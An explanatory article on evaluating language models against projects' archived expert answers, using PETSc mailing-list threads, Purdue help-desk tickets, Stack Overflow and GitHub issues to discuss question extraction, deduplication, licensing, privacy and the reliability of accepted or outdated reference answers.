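# Testing language models on a project's archived expert answers

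## What does it mean to test a language model on a project's archived answers?

Testing a language model on a project's archived answers means giving the model questions that users sent to the people behind a piece of software or a computing service, hiding the replies those users received, and scoring the model's answers against them. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The *archive* is the project's store of questions and replies, from a mailing list, forum, issue tracker or help desk, and a *thread* is one question with all its replies. Projects run such tests to find out whether a model could help users of software that few people know well, and how often its answers would mislead them.

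### One question about a rectangular matrix

PETSc is a library of numerical routines that scientists use to solve very large systems of equations on parallel computers. In September 2022, a user called fujisan asked its public mailing list whether PETSc can solve Ax = b when A is rectangular (*Problem solving Ax=b with rectangular matrix A*, 2022). The user's program kept stopping with the error "Incompatible vector local lengths". The matrix had 33 rows and 17 columns, giving 33 equations for 17 unknowns. Such a system usually has no exact solution, and the standard remedy is to find the x that brings Ax as close to b as possible (a least-squares solution).

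Pierre Jolivet, a PETSc developer, replied about two hours later that the answer was yes, but only with a solver that accepts rectangular matrices, such as KSPLSQR, which the user selects with -ksp_type lsqr. fujisan had chosen the LU preconditioner, a step that speeds up the solver, but it does not accept rectangular matrices. Jolivet named two settings that do and linked a worked example. Five days later fujisan (2022) wrote back that one of the two had worked.

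To turn this exchange into a test item, a tester gives a model only fujisan's first message. A scorer then compares the model's answer with Jolivet's, which serves as the *reference answer*. An answer that names KSPLSQR and warns about the LU setting should score well. One that tells fujisan to change the vector lengths until the error goes away should score badly, however fluent it is. In *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base*, Smith, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put much the same question to two versions of an assistant built on GPT-4o. Expert graders gave 1 point out of 4 to the answer that left KSPLSQR out and 4 to the one that recommended it.

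The models tested can have different amounts of preparation. A *general model* is a language model as its maker released it, with no training or documents specific to the project, so its information about PETSc comes only from its original training text. A *domain-tuned model* has had further training, called fine-tuning, on text from the project or its field. *Retrieval*, often called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), leaves the model unchanged while a search program finds relevant passages in the manual or in old threads and supplies them to the model with the question. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) compares all three on the same 400 help-desk questions at Purdue University's research computing center. It tests a small general model, that model after fine-tuning on 11,244 question-and-answer pairs from old tickets, and systems that retrieve passages from the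 user guides or from the tickets.

The Purdue team kept those 400 *held-out questions* out of the training data and the search index so that a system could not simply look up the replies. The team also dropped near-duplicates, because users ask the same things again. Ten years before fujisan's question, for example, another PETSc user asked how to solve Ax = b with a matrix of four rows and three columns. Brown (2012), in *Rectangular matrix*, replied in one line, asking what the user meant by "solve" and suggesting LSQR. If the archive is public, a project cannot control whether the maker of a general model has trained it on the same threads (*contamination*).

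### Four kinds of archive

Who answers, and whether anyone marks the answer as right, differs a good deal from one kind of archive to another.

On a project's mailing list, the developers themselves usually reply. According to PETSc's *Reporting Bugs, Asking Questions, and Making Suggestions*, all list mail goes automatically to every PETSc author; the user and developer lists have public archives, while a third, for maintenance problems, is private. Experienced users help too, as *Open Source Software Sustainability Models*, a 2019 white paper on software for cancer research, reports of 3D Slicer, a medical imaging program. A mailing list has no button for marking a question solved, so the only sign that a reply was right is a message like fujisan's, which the asker may not send.

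On forums such as Stack Overflow, the large question-and-answer site for programmers, anyone may reply, and the asker can mark one reply as the *accepted answer*. Microsoft, which runs a forum for its own products, lets only the asker do this and warns that an accepted answer is not always the best or final one. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* explains that the answer worked for the asker personally, and that not every asker comes back to accept one. The asker knew least when the thread began, but was the only person who could try the fix on the actual problem. GitHub hosts the code of many open projects and offers each a forum called Discussions. According to GitHub's *Moderating discussions*, people with moderating rights in the project can also mark the answer. This brings the decision closer to the *maintainers*, the people who develop the software or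 run the service and answer questions about it. *GitHub Discussions* (2021), a study of 92 projects that adopted the feature early, concluded that the involvement of core developers is crucial to its success.

An issue tracker holds bug reports and feature requests. Maintainers write many of the replies, but a thread often ends with a code change rather than an explanation, so there may be no single reply to compare a model's answer with. *Think Before You Code* (2026) uses the whole discussion as the standard instead. It sorts the comments under a GitHub issue into a fixed set of types, each with tags and a summary, does the same with the model's reasoning about that issue, and compares the two.

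Users of a service, such as a university's computing clusters, submit private help-desk tickets, which paid support staff answer. Purdue's tickets contain names, file paths, project identifiers and sometimes credentials, and the center's rules forbid sending the text to any outside service, even with identities removed. Barezi and colleagues could therefore test only models that ran on the university's own machines. They have not released their data, so nobody outside can repeat the test. An advantage of this privacy is that a general model is unlikely to have seen the questions before.

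### Why not write an exam?

A project could instead ask its experts to write questions and answers from scratch. The usual objection, a fair one, is that this takes a lot of their time. *From Queries to Criteria* (2025) studied how astronomers judge a chatbot for the research literature. It used real queries but had astronomers write new answers with citations, and its sample benchmark has 40 items. An archive can supply thousands of answers that experts have already written as part of their work.

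Questions written for a test also differ from those users ask. *The TechQA Dataset* (Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a bias in earlier test sets, where annotators read a passage before writing a question about it, so the question and passage shared much of their wording. Users, who have no such passage, describe symptoms, paste error logs and use the wrong terms. Fujisan's problem was the choice of solver, but he pasted in the program and a long error log about vector lengths and asked "What am I doing wrong?" Someone writing a question to test knowledge of KSPLSQR would be unlikely to phrase it that way. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) similarly criticizes some existing tests of software development knowledge for not starting from real users' queries and so missing what developers need.

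Archived answers can also contain knowledge that never reached the manual. Fujisan could find nothing in the documentation about PCQR, one of the two settings in Jolivet's first reply. Jolivet apologised, guessed that fujisan was reading the documentation of the released version, where the page was indeed missing, and admitted needing to stop adding features in this area and update the manual. In the same message, Jolivet also corrected a line of fujisan's code, listed six preconditioners that would work with the right setup, and explained which choices would continue to work well on larger problems. Smith and colleagues, most of them from the PETSc team, use the term "wet" knowledge for what exists only in developers' heads, and observe that users' questions prompt developers to write it down for the first time.

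The best evidence on how much support depends on such knowledge comes from *On The Evolution Of User Support Topics in Computational Science and Engineering Software* (Rupp, Balay and colleagues, 2015), which sorted the threads on PETSc's public user list from 2006 to 2014 into six categories: algorithms, beginners' questions, bugs, features, performance and runtime errors. About 40 percent were questions about features, which the researchers thought better documentation could not fully answer because of their nature. All the threads on algorithms and most of those on features required in-depth knowledge of the library, so the researchers concluded that core developers are essential to at least half of all discussions. Traffic grew from 964 emails in 2006 to 3,947 in 2014, but no category's share changed by more than eight percent between those years.

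The "half" comes from a judgement about which categories need a developer, not from a count of who replied, and the authors are PETSc developers themselves. It also excludes questions about installation, which go to the private list and would have formed the largest category. Counting them would probably lower the share, but even a smaller share would leave a large body of answers that a model could not have found in the manual.

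People tend to write to a list or forum after failing to find an answer in the manual or through a web search. Chakravarti and colleagues found that the askers on IBM's forums were overwhelmingly technical people who had already looked for the answer elsewhere. A score on archived questions therefore reflects a model's performance on difficult support questions more than in everyday use.

### What earlier datasets took as the right answer

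Researchers were mining these archives before language models could answer from them. For *Semi-automatically Extracting FAQs to Improve Accessibility of Software Development Knowledge* (2012), Henß, Monperrus and Mezini collected more than 70,000 conversations from the mailing lists of 50 open-source projects. Their software grouped the conversations by topic, picked short opening messages as questions, and chose as the answer the one reply whose vocabulary was closest to the topic's. The researchers assumed that experts use more of the field's terms. They then invited the most active committers (people who contribute code) of 32 projects to review the results, and 26 committers from 17 projects finished.

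The reviewers chose 413 questions as worth publishing and approved the answers to 337 of them, or 82 percent. They edited 78 of those answers first, so only 63 percent of the 413 passed unchanged. Of the 76 answers they rejected, 45 were wrong and 22 were imprecise. These figures don't give an error rate for mailing lists in general, because the reviewers saw only short questions, and a "wrong" answer may have been a good message that the matching software had paired with the wrong need. The study did ask people who know the project's software whether the archived answers were right before anyone relied on them, a step that many later tests skip.

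TechQA, the IBM dataset that Chakravarti and colleagues built, takes its reference answers from official documents instead of forum replies. The team started with 276,968 questions from two IBM support forums, of which 57,990 had an accepted answer. Most of those answers made no sense outside their thread. One told the asker to debug the code and guessed that a field had not yet received its value. So the team kept only the 15,918 questions whose accepted answer linked to a Technote, an official IBM support document on a specific problem. Annotators then found the shortest passage in that document that answered the question, and this passage became the reference. Five of the six annotators had no technical background, as they only had to match an expert's reply to a text without judging the reply. After further filtering, slightly more than 1,000 pairs remained. Even with the reference tied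 to an official document, two of the researchers who independently marked up 100 questions chose exactly the same passage only 61 percent of the time.

MSQA uses the forum reply itself as the reference answer. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Empower Large Language Model to Perform Better on Industrial Domain-Specific Question Answering*, gathered 32,252 question-answer pairs from Microsoft's forum. They kept only accepted answers, left out threads with several rounds of discussion and posts with images, and removed usernames and the platform's standard phrases. They set aside 572 questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own, with passages retrieved from the Azure documentation, and with help from a smaller domain-tuned model. They also had five people with knowledge of the field rank answers to 30 of the questions by similarity to the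 accepted reply. An answer therefore counts as correct if it resembles the one that satisfied the asker. Such reference answers are much easier to collect than TechQA's, which explains why MSQA is larger, but they set a looser standard.

So a score depends on the questions, the reference answers and the scoring method, and fujisan's thread shows how much each can vary. A tester could give the model the question as posted, with its code and a long error log, or reduce it to one sentence about rectangular matrices, and a model may handle one version much better than the other. The reference could be Jolivet's first reply or the longer message of 26 September, which points out a fault in fujisan's code that the first reply did not mention. A scorer who only checks for the word KSPLSQR will give full marks to an answer containing nothing else, while one who counts the words shared with Jolivet's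 reply may mark down a correct explanation for its phrasing.

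## How is an archive turned into test questions?

An unedited thread makes a poor test question. The problem is mixed with greetings, signatures and quoted mail, the user may give the decisive fact only in a later message, and the last reply is often a thank-you. A tester therefore has to pick threads that reached a solution, separate the problem from the solution, rewrite both so that each makes sense alone, remove personal data and repeated questions, and set some questions aside for the test. Purdue's help desk is a good example because Barezi and colleagues report how many tickets they dropped in the process.

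### Choosing the threads

Purdue's computing center has used three ticket systems. The team started with 15,268 tickets from 2023 onward and used none of the 19,714 in the oldest system, which ran from 2016 to 2023 and holds more tickets than the two current systems combined. Many of the old tickets concern hardware that the center has retired and documentation that no longer exists. A 2018 reply that sends a user to a queue on a cluster that has since been scrapped was correct at the time, but a model that learned it would now give bad advice. If the reply were used in a test, a model that gave the right answer for today's machines would lose points. Some of the old replies must still be correct, but someone who knows the clusters would have to read all the tickets to find them.

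| Step at Purdue | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets from the two current systems | | 15,268 |
| Drop tickets that ended without a solution | 1,153 | 14,115 |
| Drop tickets where extraction failed | 783 | 13,332 |
| Drop answers that the rewriting step could not handle | 8 | 13,324 |
| Drop answers that still claim a staff action or report a passing state | 632 | 12,692 |
| Drop exact duplicate questions | 48 | 12,644 |
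| Drop near-duplicates from the test and validation questions | 400 | 12,244 |

Besides the training pairs and the 400 test questions, the last figure includes 600 pairs for validation (deciding when to stop training).

A help desk's tickets are about its own service, but a tester using a general forum first has to find the threads that concern the project. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) searched Stack Overflow for the names of 420 Java projects and got 233,175 candidate questions. They sampled from those with accepted answers and ended with 1,318 pairs. A developer with more than 15 years of Java experience read every question and found that 249 of them, 19 percent, had nothing to do with the project whose name they contained, even though the team had already excluded projects named after ordinary words. The team kept the 249 as labeled control cases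 in the dataset, but a tester who skipped the reading would have counted them as questions about the project.

### Separating the problem from the solution

Each Purdue ticket was one long text containing the user's message, staff questions, replies, signatures, quoted email and formatting codes. A script removed the formatting and replaced email addresses and the names of users and staff with placeholders that kept the sentences grammatical. The team judged the threads too varied to split with search patterns, so it used a language model, Google's Gemma 3, to extract the user's question, written in the first person, and the resolution, written as a direct instruction. The team prompted the model to copy commands, file paths, error messages and web addresses exactly, to drop greetings, and to leave the resolution empty if the ticket had none. After retries for the tickets that came back empty,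 13,332 pairs remained.

Barezi and colleagues chose Gemma after a trial on 50 tickets, in which three commercial chatbots graded the output. Gemma scored 9.0 for identifying the user's problem, against 8.0 for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task. The team doesn't report checking the extracted pairs by hand, so any extraction errors would end up in the test as questions or answers that weren't in the original tickets.

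Bug reports can be split more finely, into symptom, cause and resolution. Guan, Xu and Rogers (2026), in *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis*, took reports from the public issue tracker of Dataverse, software that universities use to run research data repositories. Of 2,283 closed bug reports, 1,642 had at least two substantive comments. A language model divided each of these threads into the three parts and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the thread stated all of them. Guan and colleagues kept the 1,172 issues rated 3 or higher, about half of the closed bug reports.

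Other teams have avoided this reading with a mechanical rule. *CodeRepoQA* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) took the last reply from a maintainer as the reference answer, which made it possible to build a set of 585,687 GitHub issues. However, the last reply may not answer the original question, as the paper's printed example shows. A contributor to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, asks that joining sparse arrays produce a sparse array. The discussion drifts to whether the older joining functions should be removed, and in the last message a SciPy member explains that they had not suggested removing anything. A model could answer the original request perfectly and share almost no words with that message.

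### How much of the thread belongs in the question?

In an invented ticket, Sam tells a help desk that a Python script that worked last week now stops after about a minute and prints only "Killed". A staff member asks where Sam runs the script and on how much data. Sam answers that it runs on the login node, the shared machine users first connect to, and that this week's input file is 30 GB instead of 2 GB. The staff member replies that login nodes stop any program that uses more than 16 GB of memory, and that Sam should submit the script as a job on a compute node and request 64 GB.

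If the tester uses only Sam's first message, the question is unfair to the model. A system can kill a program for several reasons, so the best response is to ask for more information, as the staff member did. A model that did this would get no credit if the tester scored it against the final reply.

Someone who has read the whole thread might instead condense it into "My script dies on the login node because it needs more than 16 GB of memory. How do I run it on a compute node?" This question contains the diagnosis, which was the hard part, so any model that can explain how to submit a job will pass. A fairer version would add to Sam's first message only the facts Sam reported later, that the script runs on the login node and that the input has grown from 2 to 30 GB. The model would still have to work out from those facts that the script is hitting a memory limit. Even this version helps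 the model, because Sam mentioned the login node only after an expert knew to ask about it.

A workable rule is that the question may include facts the asker observed but not conclusions that came from the staff. This rule is easy to break by accident. The model that wrote Purdue's test questions had the whole thread in front of it, including the solution. Alebachew and colleagues warn that pairs written by a language model can carry hidden knowledge of the solution, so they kept the original Stack Overflow posts. Nobody has measured how much any such leak helped the systems tested at Purdue. A simple check would be to have the extraction model write some questions from the user's messages alone and see whether scores fall.

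Benchmarks built from GitHub issues differ in how much of the thread they show the model. *Think Before You Code* provides an issue's title and opening text but none of the later comments, because the task is to work out independently what the developers went on to discuss. It also provides pieces of the project's code from a version older than the earliest issue in the set, so that the fix is not already in it. CodeRepoQA gives the model every message before the final maintainer reply, which solves the problem of missing details. In Sam's thread, the model would get the staff member's well-aimed question and Sam's answer, but would still have to name the cause. In a longer thread, an earlier reply may already contain the solution, so that the model only has to repeat it.

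### Replies that describe what the staff did

Many help-desk replies report work that staff have done. One that Barezi and colleagues quote begins "I've added you to the standby queue" and mentions a larger storage quota. It solved the user's problem, but it is useless as a training example or a reference answer. A model trained on such replies will generate false statements that it has granted access, which it can't do. In the test, a correct explanation of how to apply for access would score worse than a false claim to have arranged it.

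The team passed every resolution through a second prompt, which left ordinary advice almost unchanged and turned staff actions into guidance. The reply about the queue would become an explanation of how to request access to it, with the technical details kept. Other replies were true only for a while, such as a notice that a cluster called Geddes was under maintenance. Rewriting missed some replies of both kinds, so the team added rules that deleted answers containing telltale phrases like "has been added". The first set of rules let through about 3 percent, including "The data depot should now be accessible". A stricter set deleted 632 pairs, 4.7 percent of the total, and the team accepts that some of them were useful.

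Barezi and colleagues found this a larger quality risk than answers the model made up, because the false claims were accurate copies of what staff had written. To repair this, a machine rewrote the staff replies, so the reference answers are now versions that no staff member has approved. Some other projects have experts do this rewriting. The fine-tuned model also learned from text rewritten the same way, which gave it an advantage on any measure of similar wording. Some questions remain unanswerable even after rewriting. Many of the test tickets concern changes to accounts or storage that only staff can make and no user guide describes, so a system that answers from the guides can be right about their contents and still score low.

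### Near-duplicates and the held-out questions

Next week a colleague of Sam's may file the same complaint in slightly different words. If one ticket is in the training data, the other is no longer a held-out question. Removing exact copies doesn't help much. At Purdue it removed only 48 pairs.

To catch the rest, the team ran each question through a small program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison between two such lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

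cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts are barely related. The team first assigned pairs to training, validation or test by ticket, so that all questions from one ticket stayed in the same set. It then deleted every test or validation question with a similarity of 0.92 or more to any training question, or to another question kept in the same set. Judging by the totals, this removed 400 pairs, about eight times as many as the search for exact copies.

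A threshold below 0.92 would also remove questions that differ only in the name of the cluster, which may have different answers, while a higher one would leave in more rewordings. The right value depends on the embedding program, so another project should read some pairs above and below a threshold before settling on it. Only the questions are compared, so two that describe the same fault in quite different words will both stay in. That seems acceptable, because recognising the same fault from a new description is part of what a support model should do.

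Guan and colleagues were less strict when they tested a system that retrieves old bug reports, removing only the tested issue's own record from the search index. The system still found a record with a similarity of 0.90 or more for 55 percent of the 1,172 issues, and one at 0.80 or more for 86 percent. These figures aren't exactly comparable with Purdue's threshold because they come from a different embedding program, but they suggest that the index still held similar records for many of the bugs. Some issues had also produced more than one record, and if the team removed only one, the others stayed available. The system scored 0.931 out of 1 for finding the right cause, against 0.238 for the same model without retrieval. Part of that gap probably comes from having near-copies to look up.

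Guan and colleagues could reply that the whole purpose of the system is to look up near-copies, and that repeats are common in real support work. Barezi and colleagues also expect repeats, starting from the view that most questions reaching such a help desk have been answered before. Their strict filter therefore removes many of the cases in which an assistant would be most useful, and their scores measure performance on newer problems. A project could report one score for questions that have a near-duplicate in the archive and another for those that don't.

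Ticket dates matter too. Purdue's split ignores them, so the training data can include tickets filed after a test question, perhaps about the same outage or the same new software version. An assistant in daily use can learn only from past data, so it would be more realistic to train on tickets up to a certain day and test on later ones.

### Which questions go missing

Each filter also changes what kind of question is left. The most common filter keeps only questions with an accepted answer. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies nf-core, a community that maintains ready-made analysis pipelines for Nextflow, a system for running many-step computations. In 895 discussions on the user forum, accepted answers were more likely where people had posted code and concrete technical evidence. Questions about cloud services,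 computing clusters and the behavior of the Nextflow language were harder to resolve, so a test set built only from accepted answers would have too few of them.

On nf-core's issue trackers, 12,471 of 15,760 issues had closed, or 79 percent. Alam and colleagues estimated how various features of an issue were associated with closure, holding the others constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of closure are the chance that an issue closes divided by the chance that it stays open, here about 3.8 to 1. Issues containing code had an odds ratio of 0.74, which would lower the odds from 3.8 to 2.8 and the chance of closure from 79 percent to about 74. Issues that described the user's system had nearly the same ratio, and longer issues were also less likely to close. These associations are modest and don't prove that the detail made the issues harder, but a filter for closed issues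 will still remove a larger share of the long, environment-specific reports. Code was associated with success on the forum but with lower odds of closure on the tracker, so there is no general correction, and each project has to look at what its own filter removed.

Filters on format have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues' Microsoft set excludes posts with images and threads with several rounds, so it has no questions that depend on a screenshot and few where the problem took time to pin down. Hu and colleagues dropped conversations that linked to outside pages, and they dropped issues with more than ten recorded events to get rid of text written by bots. These filters must also have removed some long arguments between people.

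Requiring a minimum number of questions per project also favors popular projects. Alebachew and colleagues required at least seven usable questions for each project, and only 134 of their 420 Java projects had them. They had set the entry minimum at 10 stars, the marks of approval that GitHub users give a project, but the least popular project in the final set had 958. Little-known software has few questions on Stack Overflow, so it drops out of sets like this one, although its users would gain most from a model that could answer their questions.

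The bias doesn't always make a test easier. *Think Before You Code* favors closed issues with many comments from well-known projects, which probably overrepresents contentious design questions. The Purdue team removed 1,153 unsolved tickets, or 7.6 percent of the starting number, and these likely included some of the hardest. Sorting a sample of the rejected threads by topic takes little work, and publishing the result next to the score would let readers see which users the score leaves out.

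### Licences and privacy

Under Stack Overflow's terms of service, contributors to the site and to the rest of its parent network, Stack Exchange, permanently license their posts under CC BY-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy, redistribute and build on the posts for any purpose, "even commercially", as the news site DevClass quotes the licence, provided they credit the authors and release adapted versions, such as a published test set, under the same licence. Older posts fall under earlier versions of the licence, and Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2026), a copy of the network's data kept by volunteers, comes with a list of the dates for each version.

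Stack Exchange restricts access to its data more than the licence does. Until 2024, it regularly placed a full copy on the Internet Archive, apart from a pause in 2023. According to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, the company then moved the download behind a login and made users confirm that the file is for their own use and for "projects that do not include training a large language model". The blogger Mendhak describes the login as still in place in 2026. Scoring a model on the posts fits the confirmation's wording but fine-tuning one does not, so a project that wants to compare a general model with a domain-tuned one may be unable to use the file for the tuning. Some members of the network object that CC BY-SA forbids adding such restrictions. The stated penalty for passing the data on for training is the loss of future downloads.

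Collecting the pages automatically doesn't avoid this problem. Stack Exchange's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans automated collection for any use that breaches its terms or the content licence, unless the purpose is accessibility or the company has agreed in writing. Under Stack Exchange's *API Terms of Use*, applications can use the official programming interface if they show the network as the source. The company also limits how fast outsiders can request pages and blocks some outsiders, as Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) explains. Volunteers found that the official files released on 30 June 2025 contained made-up entries, planted as watermarks, so a tester who didn't filter them out could ask a model about a made-up problem. The volunteers had found none in the December 2025 release when they uploaded it.

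Help-desk tickets raise a different problem, because the people who wrote them never agreed to publication. A second round of masking at Purdue found another 4,557 personal values, including 3,773 usernames, after the first round had looked complete. A fine-tuned model could have learned these values and repeated them to strangers. Masking can still miss names that are not on the center's lists and have no title or email address beside them. This is one reason the team has released neither the data nor the fine-tuned model.

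Because the center bans sending ticket text to outside services, the team also did the preparation on the university's own machines. However, it had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude grade the trial of 50 tickets through their ordinary chat pages, which seems to conflict with the ban. Barezi and colleagues do not explain what text they pasted in.

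## When is an archived answer a reliable reference?

An archived answer is a reliable reference if it was right for the question the user asked and is still right for the software at the time of the test. If the user tried a maintainer's reply and reported that it worked, that is good evidence that the answer was right then, but only someone who knows the current version can confirm that it still is. Most test sets rely on weaker evidence, usually an accept mark, a vote count or the name of the person who replied.

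### What an accept mark depends on

The asker who accepts an answer has usually tried the fix, but askers do not weigh every reply equally. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) studied votes and acceptances on questions with at least two answers in 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and 2014. They reconstructed the page as it stood just before each choice and estimated which features of an answer were associated with users' choices. The strongest associations were with the answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers. Askers relied on both more than voters did, and this reliance grew with the number of answers.

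Burghardt and colleagues considered whether the long answer at the top is often the best one. They found that word count had a slightly negative effect, and that the share of the page an answer filled compared with its rivals mattered instead. They admit that records of behavior can't fully separate quality from convenience, and they ask for a laboratory study.

The reputation of the person answering may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021), reputation was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance on Stack Overflow, whereas Burghardt and colleagues found that it made little difference. The two studies cover very different sets of questions, which may explain the conflicting results.

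Accepted answers are also more common in discussions that have a reply. On the forum for nf-core users, Alam and colleagues found accepted answers in 412 of 895 discussions, or 46 percent. The rate was 62.6 percent for discussions with a reply and 29.6 percent for those without.

The forum's reply count must leave out some answers for the second figure to be possible, since a question that nobody answers can't have an accepted answer. The count probably covers only posts aimed at one particular earlier post. Single-post discussions never had an accepted answer. The published percentages imply that about 347 discussions had several posts but no "reply" in this narrow sense, and that 133 of them (38 percent) had an accepted answer. The fairer comparison is therefore about 63 percent against 38 percent, which is still a large gap.

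Correctness probably explains some of that gap. A helper who asks which machine the user is on, and gets an answer, is more likely to find the cause. But an asker who is still in the conversation after five posts is also more likely to be around to press the button. Alam and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from their figures how much each explanation contributes.

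One question about using Nextflow with a particular package installer drew eight replies, 11 likes and more than 1,000 views, but no accepted answer. A tester who kept only threads with accepted answers would discard it, even if one of the replies was correct.

The accepted-answer mark also tends to stay on the same answer. Stack Overflow notes that askers may not move it when a better one is posted. On sites where moderators can set the mark, such as GitHub, they may never have had the problem themselves.

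A fix can also work and still be bad advice, and an asker who sees the error disappear has no reason to look further. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier research by Meng and colleagues, who found that accept marks, scores and reputation had misled users into adopting insecure code.

### Votes, authorship and follow-up

Votes come from more people than the acceptance mark does, but they are not independent of it because voters can see it. Burghardt and colleagues found that people were more likely to vote for the same answer after it was accepted than before. Most sites in the network also pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, where more people read it, though Stack Overflow does not. This may be why accepted answers had higher scores than others in *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches*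 (2025). In the study of Java and JavaScript answers, votes had no influence on acceptance, so acceptance seems to affect votes more than the reverse.

Even so, the correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance across the 250 communities was only 0.1 to 0.2. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that highly voted answers may be the better standard, because voters rely less than askers on an answer's position on the page. They leave that question to later research, and they had no expert verdicts to test either votes or acceptance against.

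Where there are no marks or votes, as on mailing lists, a tester has to rely more on who wrote the reply. A maintainer can often trace a symptom to its cause in the code, which few other people can do. But a maintainer may have to answer from partial information, so the reply is more reliable if it comes after the user has supplied the missing details.

A link from the thread to a code change is easier to check than any of these signs, since a tester can run the software with and without the change. The tester still has to check that the project adopted it. Across nf-core's GitHub repositories, 2,290 of 35,411 pull requests, which are proposed changes, closed without being merged. Such links are also scarce outside issue trackers. Alam and colleagues found few between nf-core's forum and its code repositories.

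A merged fix can also make the thread's advice obsolete. Once a bug is fixed, the right advice is usually to upgrade rather than use a workaround. If the reference still describes the workaround, a model will lose points for recommending the upgrade, which is simpler and better advice.

Guan and colleagues' references for Dataverse bugs are a language model's summaries of what developers wrote in commits, maintainers' confirmations and descriptions of accepted fixes. The team describes the references as human-verified, but its manual check of 123 issues covered only the grading decisions and assumed the references were correct.

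The best sign in the thread itself is a message from the user saying that the fix worked. Fujisan's message counts because it named which of the two settings had solved the problem. A reply like "Thanks, I'll try that" doesn't confirm the fix. Even a clear confirmation only shows that the symptom went away on one system. If Sam, the user in the invented ticket, reports that the script now runs with 64 GB, that confirms that a memory limit caused the failure, but not that Sam needed 64 GB rather than 40.

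### How a good answer becomes a bad reference

The main evidence on outdated answers is several years old. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched an August 2017 copy of the site's data for answers with comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since it was probably the topic there, which left 52,177 answers. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 669 and found that 167 (25 percent) were false positives, such as answers where the comment only asked whether the information was still current. They kept sampling until they had 669 confirmed obsolete answers.

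Filtering for accepted answers would have kept 44.1 percent of the 52,177 answers. The researchers found no asker who had accepted a different answer after someone pointed out the problem. In the hand-checked sample, the answerer or someone else updated the answer in 20.5 percent of cases, and somebody posted a new answer in 6.3 percent. When people did react, they took 118 days on average. In 44.8 percent of cases, a comment gave the updated solution, which a tester who copies only the answer would miss.

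Answers most often became obsolete because of changes in the libraries they relied on (31.7 percent) or in the programming language (30.9 percent). Dead or superseded links and other references accounted for 15.5 percent. In 63.8 percent of the sample, the answer still worked for people on the older version. Zhang and colleagues call these answers "legacy" and the rest, which no longer work at all, "invalid".

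In the study, 58.4 percent of the comments pointing out that an answer was obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer. The researchers conclude that most of these answers were probably out of date from the start. That may be true of the answers in the study, but the method favors early detection because people read and comment on a thread most while it is new. An answer that went stale five years later without anyone commenting on it would not be in the data.

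For the same reason, the study can't show what share of all answers is obsolete. The highest rate for any topic, 0.36 percent for Node.js, counts only answers that drew a complaint. A more systematic search by the same team gives an idea of how much goes unreported. Of the 21,591 answers that mention an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet protocols, half (10,793) cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and only 611 of these had an update. Citing a replaced document doesn't make an answer wrong, but someone would need to check the answer before using it as a reference.

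An answer can also be unreliable because it fits only one user's machine. Alam and colleagues think only 34.3 percent of the nf-core forum's cloud questions had an accepted answer because the solution often depends on local settings, credentials and policies. An accepted answer in such a thread may name a queue or a file path that exists at only one university, and a model that gives sound general advice will then look wrong. Purdue's rewriting dealt with a related problem, replies that only report what staff had done.

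Other answers are incomplete because part of the solution is elsewhere in the thread. Nf-core discussions with an accepted answer had a median of five posts, and one had 23. The accepted post in a long thread may contain only the last step, because the asker had already carried out the earlier ones. The missing part can also come after the accepted post, as Jolivet's correction of fujisan's code did.

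Many questions have several valid answers. A reference built from fujisan's closing message would include only one of Jolivet's two settings, and a careless grader would mark the other as an error. Microsoft's *Accept an answer* states that askers can accept more than one reply if several are helpful. On most sites the asker can accept only one, so the archive doesn't record which of the other replies would also have worked.

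### What ten wrong references do to a ranking

Suppose a test has 100 questions and 10 of the reference answers are out of date. Model A answers 95 questions correctly, and model B answers 85 correctly. A gets all 10 affected questions right, while B repeats the outdated answer to each.

| | 90 questions with good references | 10 questions with outdated references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: truly right | 85 | 10 | 95 |
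| B: truly right | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| A: score in the test | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| B: score in the test | 85 | 10 | 95 |

The test reverses the ranking, and nothing in the final scores would warn the tester. In general, if a model is truly right on T questions, and on the affected ones gives r right answers and repeats e outdated ones, then

score = T − r + e

For A this is 95 − 10 + 0 = 85, and for B it is 85 − 0 + 10 = 95. Each wrong reference can take a point from one model and give a point to the other, which changes the gap between them by two questions. Ten wrong references can therefore erase a lead of 20 questions or reverse a smaller one.

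The example is extreme, because real models won't split so neatly. But suppose A is right on 8 of the 10, while B is right on 2 and repeats the old answer on 5. A then scores 87 and B scores 88, even though A answers 10 more questions correctly. If both models treat the affected questions in the same way, both scores are off by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Ten wrong references in a hundred is plausible, since the committers who reviewed mailing-list answers for Henß and colleagues judged 11 percent of them wrong.

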